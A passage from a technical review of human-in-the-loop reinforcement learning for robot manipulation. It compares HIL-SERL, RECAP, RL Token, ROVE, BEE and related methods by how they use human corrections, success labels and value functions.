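An untrained policy that holds a memory card will sooner or later push it into the motherboard. HIL-SERL relies on the controller beneath the policy to keep that push gentle. The policy sends a target position ten times a second, and an *impedance controller* pulls the arm towards it a thousand times a second, as if by a damped spring:

$$F = k_p\, e + k_d\, \dot{e}$$

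(The full formula has two further terms, for forces commanded directly and for the effects of the arm's own motion.) Here $e$ is the gap between the arm's position and its target, $\dot{e}$ is the speed at which that gap changes, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ set the stiffness and the damping. If the policy chooses a target far inside the motherboard, the gap is large and so is the force. A softer spring would reduce the force but make the arm inaccurate. The controller instead caps the gap at a small distance $\Delta$, which also caps the force from the spring and damper:

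$$|F| \le k_p\Delta + 2k_d\Delta f$$

where $f$ is the controller's frequency. The second term follows because the gap can change by at most $2\Delta$, from one extreme to the other, in a single control step.

In Luo and colleagues' earlier work on SERL, delicate circuit boards needed caps on the order of micrometres. A policy restricted to movements that small would take far too long to reach the socket. The controller's cap avoids this delay because the controller takes 100 steps between policy commands, and in free space the arm follows its target at each one. With a cap of 0.1 mm, the arm could still travel up to 1 cm per command, but if something blocks it, the spring never stretches by more than 0.1 mm.

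This safeguard works even if the operator is looking away, but it limits only force. A robot can still drop a part or gently knock something over. The safeguard also did not apply to two fast tasks, flipping an object in a pan and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, in which the policy commanded forces directly. Luo and colleagues do not report a separate count of constraint violations, but they say the computer started up after the robot assembled a motherboard with the finished policies.

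### Perfect scores on twelve tasks

The finished policies succeeded in all 100 test trials of every task. The main comparison was HG-DAgger, which learns by behaviour cloning from demonstrations and corrections:

| Task | Training (hours) | Success with cloning | Seconds per attempt: cloning | Seconds per attempt: HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
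| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 | 77% | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 | 79% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Car dashboard, two arms | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Passing an object between arms | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
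| Timing belt, two arms | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whipping out a Jenga block | 1.25 | 8% | – | – |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Cloning averaged 49.7%, and the HIL-SERL policies were 1.8 times faster on average. In another test, the robot assembled the whole shelf in ten out of ten attempts, compared with one out of ten for cloning. It used three separately trained policies with scripted movements between them, and each policy had up to two tries.

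The amount of human data does not explain the gap. In all but the Jenga and flipping tasks, the cloned policies started from as many demonstrations as HIL-SERL and then practised for as many episodes, with a similar number of corrections. Takeovers were impractical in those two tasks, so Luo and colleagues cloned 50 and 200 demonstrations, more than the 20 to 30 that HIL-SERL used. Unlike the cloned policies, HIL-SERL also had a reward, which let it learn from the robot's own attempts.

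Luo and colleagues also examined the gripper's paths during memory-card training. Under HIL-SERL, the paths gradually formed a funnel that narrowed towards the slot. Inside the funnel, the critic assigned a much higher value to the right action than to slightly different ones. Under HG-DAgger, the paths stayed more scattered. On the dashboard task, the robot learned to lift both arms and try again when the pins jammed.

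A policy that fails 3% of the time would still score 100 out of 100 in about one of every 20 tests, and a failure rate of 3% could matter on a production line. The starting positions also varied by only a few centimetres, and in some tasks not at all.

### What the corrections added

To find out how much each kind of human input contributed, Luo and colleagues trained versions without it:

| Human input besides the success classifier | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
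|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 to 30 demonstrations, with corrections where practical | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The robot learned none of the three tasks without human input. On the memory card and dashboard tasks, ten times the usual number of demonstrations did not make up for the lack of corrections. The flipping task provides little evidence about corrections because it was one of the two tasks in which takeovers were impractical.

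Three other ways of combining 200 demonstrations with reinforcement learning had average success rates between 32% and 57%. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the methods either relying on cloned policies or staying close to the demonstrations, which limits them where cloning works badly.

Easier tasks may not need corrections. SERL used none, and with 20 demonstrations it learned to insert a circuit-board component in 20 minutes and to route a cable through a clip in 31. Both policies succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials, while policies cloned from 100 demonstrations succeeded in about 10% and 20% of trials, respectively. Researchers at another university set up SERL in under three hours, and their robot learned in 19 minutes to insert a peg, succeeding in every trial.

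### When the person finishes the job

Luo and colleagues warn operators not to keep making long takeovers that end in success, because these inflate the critic's estimates and can make training unstable. Their own operators began with long takeovers and made shorter ones as the policy improved.

Suppose the robot wedges a memory card at an angle, and a person takes over, frees it and completes the insertion 40 steps later. Luo and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.97 for this task, so the reward, discounted back to the takeover, is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 0.30. If the robot could not have freed the card by itself, the correct value for its own policy at that point is close to zero.

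This error can still occur early in training, although the critic's target should in theory prevent it by using the action that the current policy would take next, not the person's. The data don't yet show what follows the policy's action from that position, so the critic has to estimate its value from the person's successful actions nearby. Later updates carry the inflated value back to the steps that wedged the card, and the policy learns to repeat them.

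Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, designed a correction for this, called PACT. A small network learns from the demonstrations to estimate how far the task has progressed. If the estimate drops before a takeover, PACT marks that stretch as bad. It then compares the critic's values for the robot's proposed action $a_n$ and the person's action $a_h$ at the moment of the takeover:

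$$A = \max\big(Q(s,a_n) - Q(s,a_h),\ 0\big)$$

If the critic rates the robot's action higher than the person's, PACT lowers the targets in the bad stretch by up to $A$, with the largest reductions near its end. Once the critic ranks the two actions correctly, $A$ is zero and the targets return to normal. PACT also trains the policy directly to move towards the person's action and away from the robot's.

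On five real tasks, average success rose from 58% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% with PACT, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47% to 32%. The largest gain was on an assembly task, from 10% to 62.5%. Because PACT changes both the critic and the policy, these results do not show how much of the gain came from removing inflated values.

### Loosening imitation where people are inconsistent: SiLRI

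Some parts of a task are hard even for the person at the controls. Zhao and colleagues recorded people picking up a decorative Chinese knot and hanging it on a small hook. Everyone picked it up in much the same way, but their movements varied widely near the hook. A robot should probably copy how people pick up the knot and work out how to hang it for itself.

Their algorithm, SiLRI, trains an additional network on the demonstrations and corrections to predict the person's average action $h(s)$ in each state, and how much such actions vary, $\sigma(s)$. The policy must stay within a distance of the average that depends on this variation:

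$$\lVert \pi(s) - h(s)\rVert \le \kappa\,\sigma(s)$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. To enforce this, SiLRI learns a weight $\lambda(s)$ for every state and trains the policy with

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda(s)\,\lVert \pi(s)-h(s)\rVert^2}{1+\lambda(s)}\right]$$

The weight $\lambda$ grows while the policy is too far from the person's average action and shrinks once it is close enough. When $\lambda$ is 1, imitation and reward count equally. In a cabinet-opening task, the average weight quickly rose above 1 and later settled at around 0.3, where imitation made up about 23% of the total.

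Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on eight tasks with two types of robot arm. SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. After training, they ran 15 trials per method on four tasks, then 15 more in which they moved the object while the robot was working. The table gives the success rate without and then with this disturbance:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI |
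|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bin | 93% / 7% | 93% / 33% | 100% / 93% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 53% / 27% | 27% / 20% | 67% / 47% |
| Hanging the knot | 53% / 27% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 53% |
| Picking up a spoon | 87% / 27% | 47% / 27% | 87% / 80% |

HG-DAgger did better than the reinforcement learning methods in the first ten minutes of training, but its success rate on the knot task later fell to 40% as more clumsy corrections entered the data. With a fixed imitation weight of 0.5, the policy for the bin task also learned quickly and then got worse.

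SiLRI also depended less on the operator's skill. On the block-pushing task, a practised operator needed 99 steps on average and an unpractised one 125. Averaged over training runs with both operators, SiLRI reached about 74% and HG-DAgger 63%, and HG-DAgger's results varied much more.

A weakness of this approach is that it measures an operator's consistency, not skill. If an operator makes the same mistake every time, the variation is small and SiLRI copies the mistake closely. HACO's supervisors, who made its cars cautious by braking at every sign of trouble, would have been rated very reliable by this measure.

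Zhao and colleagues also wrote rules for when to intervene, because the timing strongly affected all the reinforcement learning methods:

1. Complete the task by hand in the first three to five episodes.
2. When the robot goes badly off course, let it continue until time runs out.
3. If it goes wrong twice in the same place, step in earlier there in the next episode.
4. After five failures in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

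They admit that operators could not follow these rules exactly. The second rule also requires a setting where failure is harmless. Zhao and colleagues confined the arm to a box-shaped region, which protects a bin lid well enough but perhaps not a glass.

### Treating a correction as a preference: OHP-RL

A correction can also be useful when it is not worth copying. In *OHP-RL* (2026), Mo, Li and colleagues treat each takeover as evidence that the person's action $a_h$ was better than the robot's action $a_n$, much as Cai and colleagues did for simulated cars. Alongside the usual losses, they train the policy with

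$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[g(s)\big(\lVert a - a_h\rVert - \lVert a - a_n\rVert\big)\Big], \qquad a \sim \pi(s)$$

This pulls the policy's current action $a$ towards the person's action and pushes it away from the rejected one. The *gate* $g(s)$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. A separate network learns it. In states where a person took over, its target is

$$g_{\text{target}}(s) = \sigma\big(Q(s,a_h) - Q(s,a)\big)$$

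where $\sigma$ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the critic still rates the person's action above the policy's, the gate opens further. In states where the robot acted alone, training pushes the gate towards zero. The gate never closes completely at a takeover, though. Equal values give a target of 0.5, and since the only reward is a single 1 for success, the target stays roughly between 0.27 and 0.73.

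Mo and colleagues tested the finished policies on three real tasks, without human help:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | Modified PVP | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 26% | 36% | 32% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 34% | 66% | 68% |

HACO, which ignores the task reward, had a success rate of at most 6% on any task. Removing the reward-based policy loss from OHP-RL lowered its success rate on the bell task from 100% to 34%. Preferences from takeovers therefore helped a great deal when combined with the reward, but could not replace it.

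On the sandbag task, OHP-RL succeeded 68% of the time and SiLRI 66% when the operator guided the arm back to a good path. When the researchers made the corrections coarser, so that the operator just moved the arm to a safe area, OHP-RL's success rate fell to 52% and SiLRI's to 30%. SiLRI copies the corrections, and copying a move to safety does not advance the task, whereas OHP-RL learns that the correction was better than what the robot was doing, which is still true of a coarse one.

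In the bell task, takeovers also conveyed a safety requirement that was missing from the reward. A success classifier rewards any press, including a fast sideways swipe that could tip the bell over. Operators stepped in when the arm came from the side. The policy trained without the preference loss often moved sideways close to the bell, while the OHP-RL policy came down from above.

### One policy per task, with an operator present

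Other laboratories have not matched HIL-SERL's perfect scores. It averaged 58% in Liu and colleagues' tests, and ranged from 0% to 93% in Zhao and colleagues' and from 16% to 98% in Mo and colleagues'. Each group was promoting a rival method, and their tasks and training times differed from the originals. Zhao and colleagues also moved objects by up to 30 cm and let the gripper rotate freely, which gave the robot far more to explore. The original results are best read as what experienced operators can achieve when the robot practises in a small, well-controlled space.

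Training takes moderate effort, but it must be repeated for every task. The twelve policies took about 24 hours to train in total. Each started without any skills from the others, and none can do another's task. Luo and colleagues did not test them in unstructured surroundings and are unsure whether the method would work for much longer tasks.

An operator also has to stay at the robot throughout training. Even when takeovers become rare, somebody must watch in case another is needed, and in several tasks, including the dashboard and the timing belt, a person put the parts back after each attempt. A later system, AutoSERL, removes the operator. Other researchers use corrections to improve large models that can already perform many tasks.

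## Correcting and rating a general-purpose robot model: π*0.6

HIL-SERL trains a small network from scratch for every task, whereas Physical Intelligence has used the same kinds of human help to improve a large model that could already attempt many tasks. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) calls the method RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies). RECAP starts from a version of π0.6, the vision-language-action model in the Ethernet experiment, and trains a specialist for each task. The specialists folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso on a commercial machine.

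After an initial set of demonstrations, each round of training goes like this:

1. The robot attempts the task many times with its current policy. In some attempts it works alone, and in others an expert watches and can take over.
2. People label each attempt a success or a failure.
3. The algorithm trains a value function on all the data collected so far.
4. It uses the value function to tag every action as good or bad, then retrains the policy on all the data with these tags.

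HIL-SERL updates its networks while the robot practises, whereas RECAP does so only after a whole batch of attempts. The conference version, *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), reports that a round takes about 200 hours of computing on average on an H100, a data-centre chip. Each round restarts from the pretrained model instead of the previous round's policy, because small errors could otherwise build up from round to round.

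### One label for thousands of steps

The raters check several things, such as whether a shirt is neatly folded and in the right place, and the researchers combine their answers into a single label. An espresso attempt can last up to 200 seconds at 50 commands a second, so one label can cover as many as 10,000 steps.

The reward at step $t$ of an attempt that ends at step $T$ is

$$
r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt succeeded}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt failed}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
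$$

where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. Every step costs 1, so a faster success earns more than a slow one, and any success earns more than a failure. The same penalty applies to every kind of failure. An espresso attempt fails if the robot spills the coffee, but also if it runs out of time, so this reward does not treat constraint violations separately.

Rewards are not discounted, so the value of a state is minus the number of steps left when the attempt is certain to succeed. The value function learns to predict this value from the camera images and the written instruction. It trains directly on how each recorded attempt turned out, without the step-by-step updates that HIL-SERL's critic uses. Amin and colleagues accept that this method is less powerful in principle, but found it simple and reliable.

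The prediction also reflects the risk of failure. If half the attempts that pass through a state succeed 500 steps later and the other half fail with a total reward of −3,000, the value of that state is −1,750.

This makes it possible to find mistakes well before their consequences appear. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π\*0.6* (2025), gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter at the wrong angle and later struggles to insert it as a result. If attempts with that grasp usually go badly, the predicted value drops as soon as the robot picks up the portafilter.

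### From predicted steps to an advantage

The advantage of an action compares the value before it with what happened over the next $N$ steps:

$$A(o_t,a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. Suppose the value function predicts that 100 steps are left, and 20 steps later it predicts 60. The robot has paid 20 for the time, and the value has risen from −100 to −60, so the advantage is

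$$-20 + (-60) - (-100) = +20$$

In 20 steps, the robot made 40 steps' worth of progress. If the prediction had fallen to 80, the advantage would be zero, because the robot would have progressed as fast as expected. If the robot had dropped a sleeve and the prediction had risen to 110, the advantage would be −30. During training on a particular task, Amin and colleagues look 50 steps ahead, or one second.

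An action gets a positive tag if its advantage is above a threshold, and a negative tag if not. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's latest attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already did reliably but slowly, they raised the threshold so that only about 10% did. An action with an advantage of +20 could therefore get a negative tag on a task with a high threshold.

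### Training on good and bad actions together

The tag is a short piece of text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", that the model receives along with the instruction. The policy $\pi_\theta$ then learns to reproduce the recorded actions, both with and without the tag:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,\ell)\;-\;\alpha\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid I_t,o_t,\ell)\Big]$$

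Here $\ell$ is the instruction, $I_t$ is the tag and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. In practice, the researchers randomly leave out the tag 30% of the time instead of using $\alpha$.

Both terms are ordinary imitation, and much of the data shows the robot performing badly. The improvement comes when the robot uses the finished policy, because the tag is then always positive. Suppose that 80% of the recorded attempts grip a shirt by the hem and 20% by the shoulder, and that a quarter of the hem grips and three quarters of the shoulder grips earned a positive tag. Plain behaviour cloning would choose the shoulder 20% of the time. Among the positively tagged grips, the shoulder accounts for

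$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.75}{0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.8 \times 0.25} \approx 43\%$$

so the policy with a positive tag chooses it 43% of the time. The next round of practice then contains more shoulder grips. The researchers can also strengthen the effect of the tag without retraining, but if they strengthen it too much, the movements can become overly aggressive.

This approach suits large models. Many reinforcement learning algorithms need the probability of each action, and π0.6 generates movements in a way that makes that probability hard to calculate. On the T-shirts and shorts task, Amin and colleagues trained two standard alternatives on the same data, and neither improved much on the policy trained from demonstrations. One, advantage-weighted regression, copies good actions strongly and mostly ignores bad ones. Its policy succeeded fairly often but was much slower.

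### Why every correction gets a positive tag

Amin and colleagues tag every action in a correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts. They assume, as DAgger does, that an expert's actions are worth copying. Corrections can also add new actions to the data, whereas tags can only make the policy favor some of the actions already there. For example, if the data contain no example of gripping the shirt by the shoulder, an operator can demonstrate that grip during a takeover.

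The researchers do not consider corrections ideal training data. A takeover disrupts the task, and even experts vary in how well they correct. Corrections also do little to improve subtler qualities such as overall speed. The researchers used none for T-shirts and shorts, because the robot had become nearly as fast as the expert and it was hard to step in usefully. They rely on corrections to fix large mistakes and on the robot's own attempts to refine the details.

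The value function still tags the robot's actions before a takeover, so a needless takeover only adds a stretch of human control. In EIL or PVP, it would mark those earlier actions as bad. A clumsy takeover is a greater danger because the policy learns to reproduce the operator's hesitation whenever the tag is positive.

Rescued attempts can also inflate the value function's estimates. If an operator saves an attempt and the raters count it as a success, the states before the takeover appear to lead to success, even if the robot would have failed alone. Luo and colleagues warned of a similar problem in HIL-SERL. Attempts without an operator reduce the inflation because they show what happens when nobody steps in.

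### Laundry, coffee and boxes

| Task | Attempts alone | Attempts with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 per round, two rounds | None | 50% more successes per hour; success above 90% |
| Diverse laundry | 450 | 287 | More than twice as many successes per hour; about half as many failures |
| Espresso | 414, one round | 429, one round | More than twice as many successes per hour; about half as many failures |
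| Box assembly | 600 per round, two rounds | 360 per round, two rounds | Successes per hour fell after the first round, then roughly doubled |

Each comparison is with the same model after training on demonstrations of the task. The final policies succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task except diverse laundry, where the researchers measured success on button-up shirts, one of the hardest of the 11 item types. Most of the remaining failures on the box task happened because the robot reached the ten-minute limit.

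Physical Intelligence also ran the policies for long periods. One made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home that was new to the robot. In a factory, the robot assembled 59 boxes for packaging chocolates. These runs show that the policies can keep working for hours, but they are less informative about failure rates than the controlled tests, which took place in the same settings as training.

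The espresso and box results come from training on both corrections and the robot's own attempts, so we can't tell from them how much the corrections contributed. On T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues found that a policy trained only on demonstrations and corrections did worse than one also trained on the robot's own attempts. They report that which of the two kinds of data helps more depends on the task, and that using both generally works best.

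Each of these policies is a specialist, although a later general model, π0.7, matched them.

### Removing one mistake without corrections

In another experiment, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up. The researchers laid the shirt flat in a position that often led the earlier policy to fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues say it learned this without corrections or new demonstrations.

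However, an appendix to the 2025 version lists 280 and 378 attempts with corrections among the data collected for this experiment, alongside about 1,000 attempts without them. The researchers may have left the corrections out of the training, but they do not say so in the appendix. The T-shirts and shorts task is clearer evidence that RECAP can work without corrections, although the robot already succeeded at it most of the time and mainly became faster.

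If the 97% result did come from the robot's attempts alone, it fits the way the tags work. The earlier policy often failed with the collar but sometimes succeeded, so the data contained correct folds, and the success labels were enough to identify them. If a robot never succeeded, the value function would have no successful attempts to identify, and someone would have to demonstrate a solution.

The damage a failure can cause matters too. A robot can harmlessly fold a shirt wrong hundreds of times. If it dropped a full portafilter or spilled hot coffee that often, an operator would have good reason to step in, even if the robot could eventually learn from the failures.

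### Weighting data by its distance from a takeover: Sirius

An earlier system, Sirius, also learned from a mixture of human and robot actions, but without success labels or a value function. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues designed it for robots that improve while they work, with an operator who makes sure every job gets done (*Robot Learning on the Job*, 2023).

Sirius sorts the data into four classes: demonstrations, corrections, the robot's actions just before a takeover, and its other actions. It then trains the policy by behaviour cloning, giving each class $c$ a weight:

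$$w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

$P(c)$ is the share of the data in class $c$, and $P^*(c)$ is the share that class should have in training. If corrections make up 10% of the data and should count for 50%, each correction gets a weight of 5. Corrections get extra weight, as in IWR. Actions just before a takeover get a low weight because they presumably prompted the operator to step in.

Liu and colleagues had good reason not to learn values. In their setup, the operator rescues every attempt that goes wrong, so all the data ends in success, and they found that reinforcement learning methods struggled to learn values from it. RECAP gets examples of failure from attempts where nobody intervenes, so it needs a setting where the robot is allowed to fail.

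Sirius improved the policy's success rate over the best earlier methods by 8% on two simulated tasks and 27% on two real-robot tasks. It performed as well or better when it kept only 15% of the data, which matters for a robot that collects data throughout its working life.

Sirius's weights depend entirely on when the operator steps in. If a robot grasps a portafilter badly and the operator takes over during the insertion, half a minute later, Sirius reduces the weight of the failed insertion but still copies the grasp. RECAP can trace the failure to the grasp if it has trained on enough attempts to predict the grasp's consequences. A needless takeover also makes Sirius ignore acceptable actions, but this does less harm than in PVP, which would train the policy to avoid them.

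### Practising only the hardest seconds: RL Token

RECAP retrains the whole model to improve a whole task. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced its next method, RL Token, which improves only the hardest part of a task and needs minutes to hours of robot data. Xu and colleagues used it for plugging in an Ethernet cable, driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie and plugging in a charger. The large model does the easy part of the task, such as picking up the screwdriver. A person then decides when to hand over to a small actor, which practises the last 5 to 20 seconds. The large model can later learn from these decisions to make the switch by itself.

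The name refers to the *RL token*, a compressed summary of the VLA's internal signals that the actor and critic receive. A small network compresses the signals into a single list of numbers, and a second network tries to reconstruct them from that list. Training both networks on the reconstruction error forces the token to keep as much useful information as possible. When Xu and colleagues replaced the token with the output of a standard image network, the robot completed half as many insertions in the same time.

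The actor's loss balances the critic's estimate against the distance from the VLA's proposed movement $\tilde{a}$:

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-Q(s,a) + \beta\,\lVert a - \tilde{a}\rVert^2\Big]$$

The constant $\beta$ determines how closely the actor must follow the proposal. Setting it to zero hurt performance more than any other change the researchers tested. The actor also receives the proposal as an input and could copy it, so the algorithm sometimes omits that input during training.

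When a person takes over, the algorithm stores their action in place of the VLA's proposal, and the second term of the loss then pulls the actor towards that action. Unlike RECAP's positive tag, this term competes with the critic's estimates, so the actor can move away from a correction if the critic rates another action higher.

Training took 400 to 1,000 attempts per task, or between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data excluding resets. On the Ethernet task, half of the final policy's insertions were faster than every human demonstration. If the plug did not go in at once, the robot pressed and wiggled it, which none of the demonstrators had done. In tests of the whole task, where errors from earlier stages also counted, RL Token improved the success rate by 40% for the screw and 60% for the zip tie.

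HIL-SERL did not learn the Ethernet task with the same amount of data. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the method choosing one action at a time, which slows learning when attempts are long. Their robot received 50 commands a second, compared with 10 in HIL-SERL's original experiments, so this test was harder for HIL-SERL than the tasks it was designed for.

Xu and colleagues suggest that learned models could eventually take over some of the person's work, such as judging each attempt.

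### When the takeover itself is clumsy: ROVE

Physical Intelligence's operators control two arms with simple grippers. Taking over a humanoid with many-jointed hands is much harder. *ROVE* (2026), from carmaker XPENG's robotics division, tests what happens when the corrections are poor.

The robot's policy controls 50 quantities, including every finger joint. When the robot is about to fail, a supervisor pauses it. An operator in a motion-capture suit and a VR headset then copies the robot's pose before taking control. The match is never perfect, and the operator cannot feel what the robot is touching. Even skilled operators often hesitate at first or pull the hand back. The researchers call this the *adaptation* stage, which comes before *recovery*.

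Training the robot to copy these corrections with HG-DAgger made it perform worse on two tasks, wiping writing off a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster. On both tasks, it moved hesitantly and succeeded less often than the policy trained only on demonstrations.

ROVE keeps RECAP's tags but changes how it trains the value function. When an operator takes over during an attempt, ROVE applies the failure penalty at the end of the adaptation stage, as if the attempt had failed there and a new one had begun. The states before the takeover therefore get low values even if the operator then completes the task, which keeps the rescue from making the robot's mistakes look successful.

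ROVE also makes the value function optimistic. An ordinary value function predicts the average result from a state, and clumsy attempts drag that average down. ROVE trains with

$$L(V) = \mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\big(\hat{V} - V(s)\big)^2\Big], \qquad w = \begin{cases} 0.7 & \text{if } \hat{V} > V(s)\\ 0.3 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat{V}$ is the value that the recorded data suggest. Results that are better than predicted count more than twice as much as results that are worse. If half the attempts from a state are worth −100 and the other half −300, the ordinary average is −200 and the optimistic estimate is −160. An action then has to lead towards the better outcomes to earn a positive tag. The drawback is that a few lucky attempts can make a state look better than it is.

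ROVE's value function rates human actions the same way it rates the robot's, and only the top 30% of all actions get a positive tag, so human actions do not get one automatically. For each task, the researchers also filmed 180 attempts by a person wearing a head-mounted camera, half of them deliberate failures. These videos contain no robot actions to copy, but they help train the value function to recognize progress and failure.

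| Task | Success rate, start to finish | New attempts over three rounds | Share of time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a whiteboard | 45% to 80% | 232 | 25.5% |
| Putting bread in a toaster | 56.7% to 86.7% | 270 | 4.5% |

On average, ROVE also outperformed a version of RECAP trained on the same robot data. That version tagged all the operators' recovery actions as positive, but it used a different value function too, so the comparison does not show that the tags caused the difference.

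In a more specific test on the whiteboard, the researchers moved the penalty from the end of the adaptation stage to the start of the takeover, and success fell from 65% to 50%. With 20 trials each, that is a difference of three successes, which could be chance. Both versions used a longer lookahead than the standard one, which reached 80%.

### Corrections as evidence about where to search: BEE

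The most recent of these methods, BEE, comes from the robot maker AgiBot and builds on RL Token. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that RL Token replaces the VLA's proposal with the person's action in the stored data. In use, however, the actor always receives the VLA's proposal, so the corrections give it little practice in turning a faulty proposal into a good action.

BEE stores both. A separate network, the *correction model*, learns to predict how a person would change each proposal. For every dimension $i$ of the action, such as the angle of one joint, it predicts the corrected value $\hat{a}_i$ and how much people's corrections vary, $\sigma_i$. The policy then looks for actions with high estimated value while staying within a limit:

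$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{(a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

Here $D$ is the number of dimensions and $\varepsilon$ is a constant. SiLRI also lets the policy depart further from people's actions when those actions vary more, but it sets a single limit for the whole action, while BEE's limit can differ between joints. When a person corrected the arm as it plugged in a phone charger, the corrections varied about three times as much at the wrist-end joint as at the most consistent joint. The same deviation from the prediction therefore counts about nine times as much at the most consistent joint as at the wrist-end joint.

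A correction in BEE thus marks out a region for the robot to search, and the reward determines which action in that region is best. Zhao and colleagues compared this with RL Token and with DSRL, which steers a frozen VLA by choosing the random noise that it turns into movements. DSRL uses no corrections. The table gives success rates:

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | DSRL | RL Token | BEE |
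|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30% | 76.7% | 90% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

People controlled the robot for 30.5% of the training steps with BEE and 49% with RL Token, averaged over the four tasks.

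DSRL's results fit the explanation of when corrections are necessary. It did well with the charger, which the robot could already plug in 90% of the time, but made little progress with the snack packet, which the robot had never managed to hang up. The two methods that used corrections did better with the packet, though only BEE did well. A version of BEE that trained the policy directly on the raw corrections was much less successful with it, so the benefit of corrections depended on how the algorithm used them.

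BEE's advantage over RL Token is probably smaller than the difference between their averages. RL Token has no public code, so Zhao and colleagues wrote their own version. They allowed 70 attempts of online practice on each real task, after about 20 attempts with corrections, whereas Xu and colleagues had used at least 400. With about three times as much data, RL Token reached 96.7% on the charger task, so BEE's advantage there is mainly that it learns faster. The success rates for the charger and cloth tasks also cover only the final, most precise part of each task.

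Copying corrections also did harm on the charger task, where training with DAgger lowered the VLA's success rate from 90% to 63.3%. DAgger caused no such drop in Xu and colleagues' Ethernet experiment, so the outcome seems to depend on the operators, the controls and the amount of data. RECAP's positive tags carry the same risk, although its policy also learns from the robot's own successes.

Like SiLRI, BEE would keep the policy close to a mistake that an operator makes consistently. Zhao and colleagues also note that the estimates of variation are less reliable where there are few corrections. They have not yet extended the method to several operators, whose habits may differ.

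## Reward feedback from people who compare behaviours

Few people could steer a one-legged robot through a backflip, but most people can recognise a good one and teach the robot by judging its attempts. RECAP's raters gave each attempt one success label. People can also give finer judgements by scoring single actions or saying which of two attempts is better.

### What people mean by a reward

The simplest design gives the person direct control of the reward. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested it in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), where they asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The teachers could send the robot a number between −1 and 1 at any time, and could click on an object to attach the number to that object. The algorithm treated every number as a reward for what the robot had just done. Thirteen people completed the training, one failed,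 and a software error interrupted the other four.

Fifteen of the 18 people praised the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. They apparently wanted the robot to pick it up next, but the algorithm processed the praise as approval of the current situation. About 70% of all rewards were positive, and most people gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was doing badly. They also gave rewards more often as training went on, although this kind of algorithm benefits more from early ones.

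Generous praise can teach a learner not to finish its task, because reinforcement learning adds rewards up. Suppose a teacher gives a reward of 1 for every sensible step in baking a cake, including each stir of the batter, and the attempt ends when the cake goes into the oven. With the discount factor of 0.75 that Thomaz and colleagues used, putting the cake in the oven is worth 1 and stirring for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.75), or 4, so a learner that maximises the discounted sum will keep stirring.

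TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, avoids this by predicting the person's approval instead of accumulating it. It trains a model $\hat{H}(s,a)$ of the score the person would give to each action, and the robot picks

$$a = \arg\max_{a}\hat{H}(s,a)$$

TAMER assumes that the person has already taken later consequences into account, so it does not add up future scores. The robot keeps stirring only if the person would approve of that more than of using the oven. The method still needs people to score similar behaviour similarly.

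### From choices to a reward function

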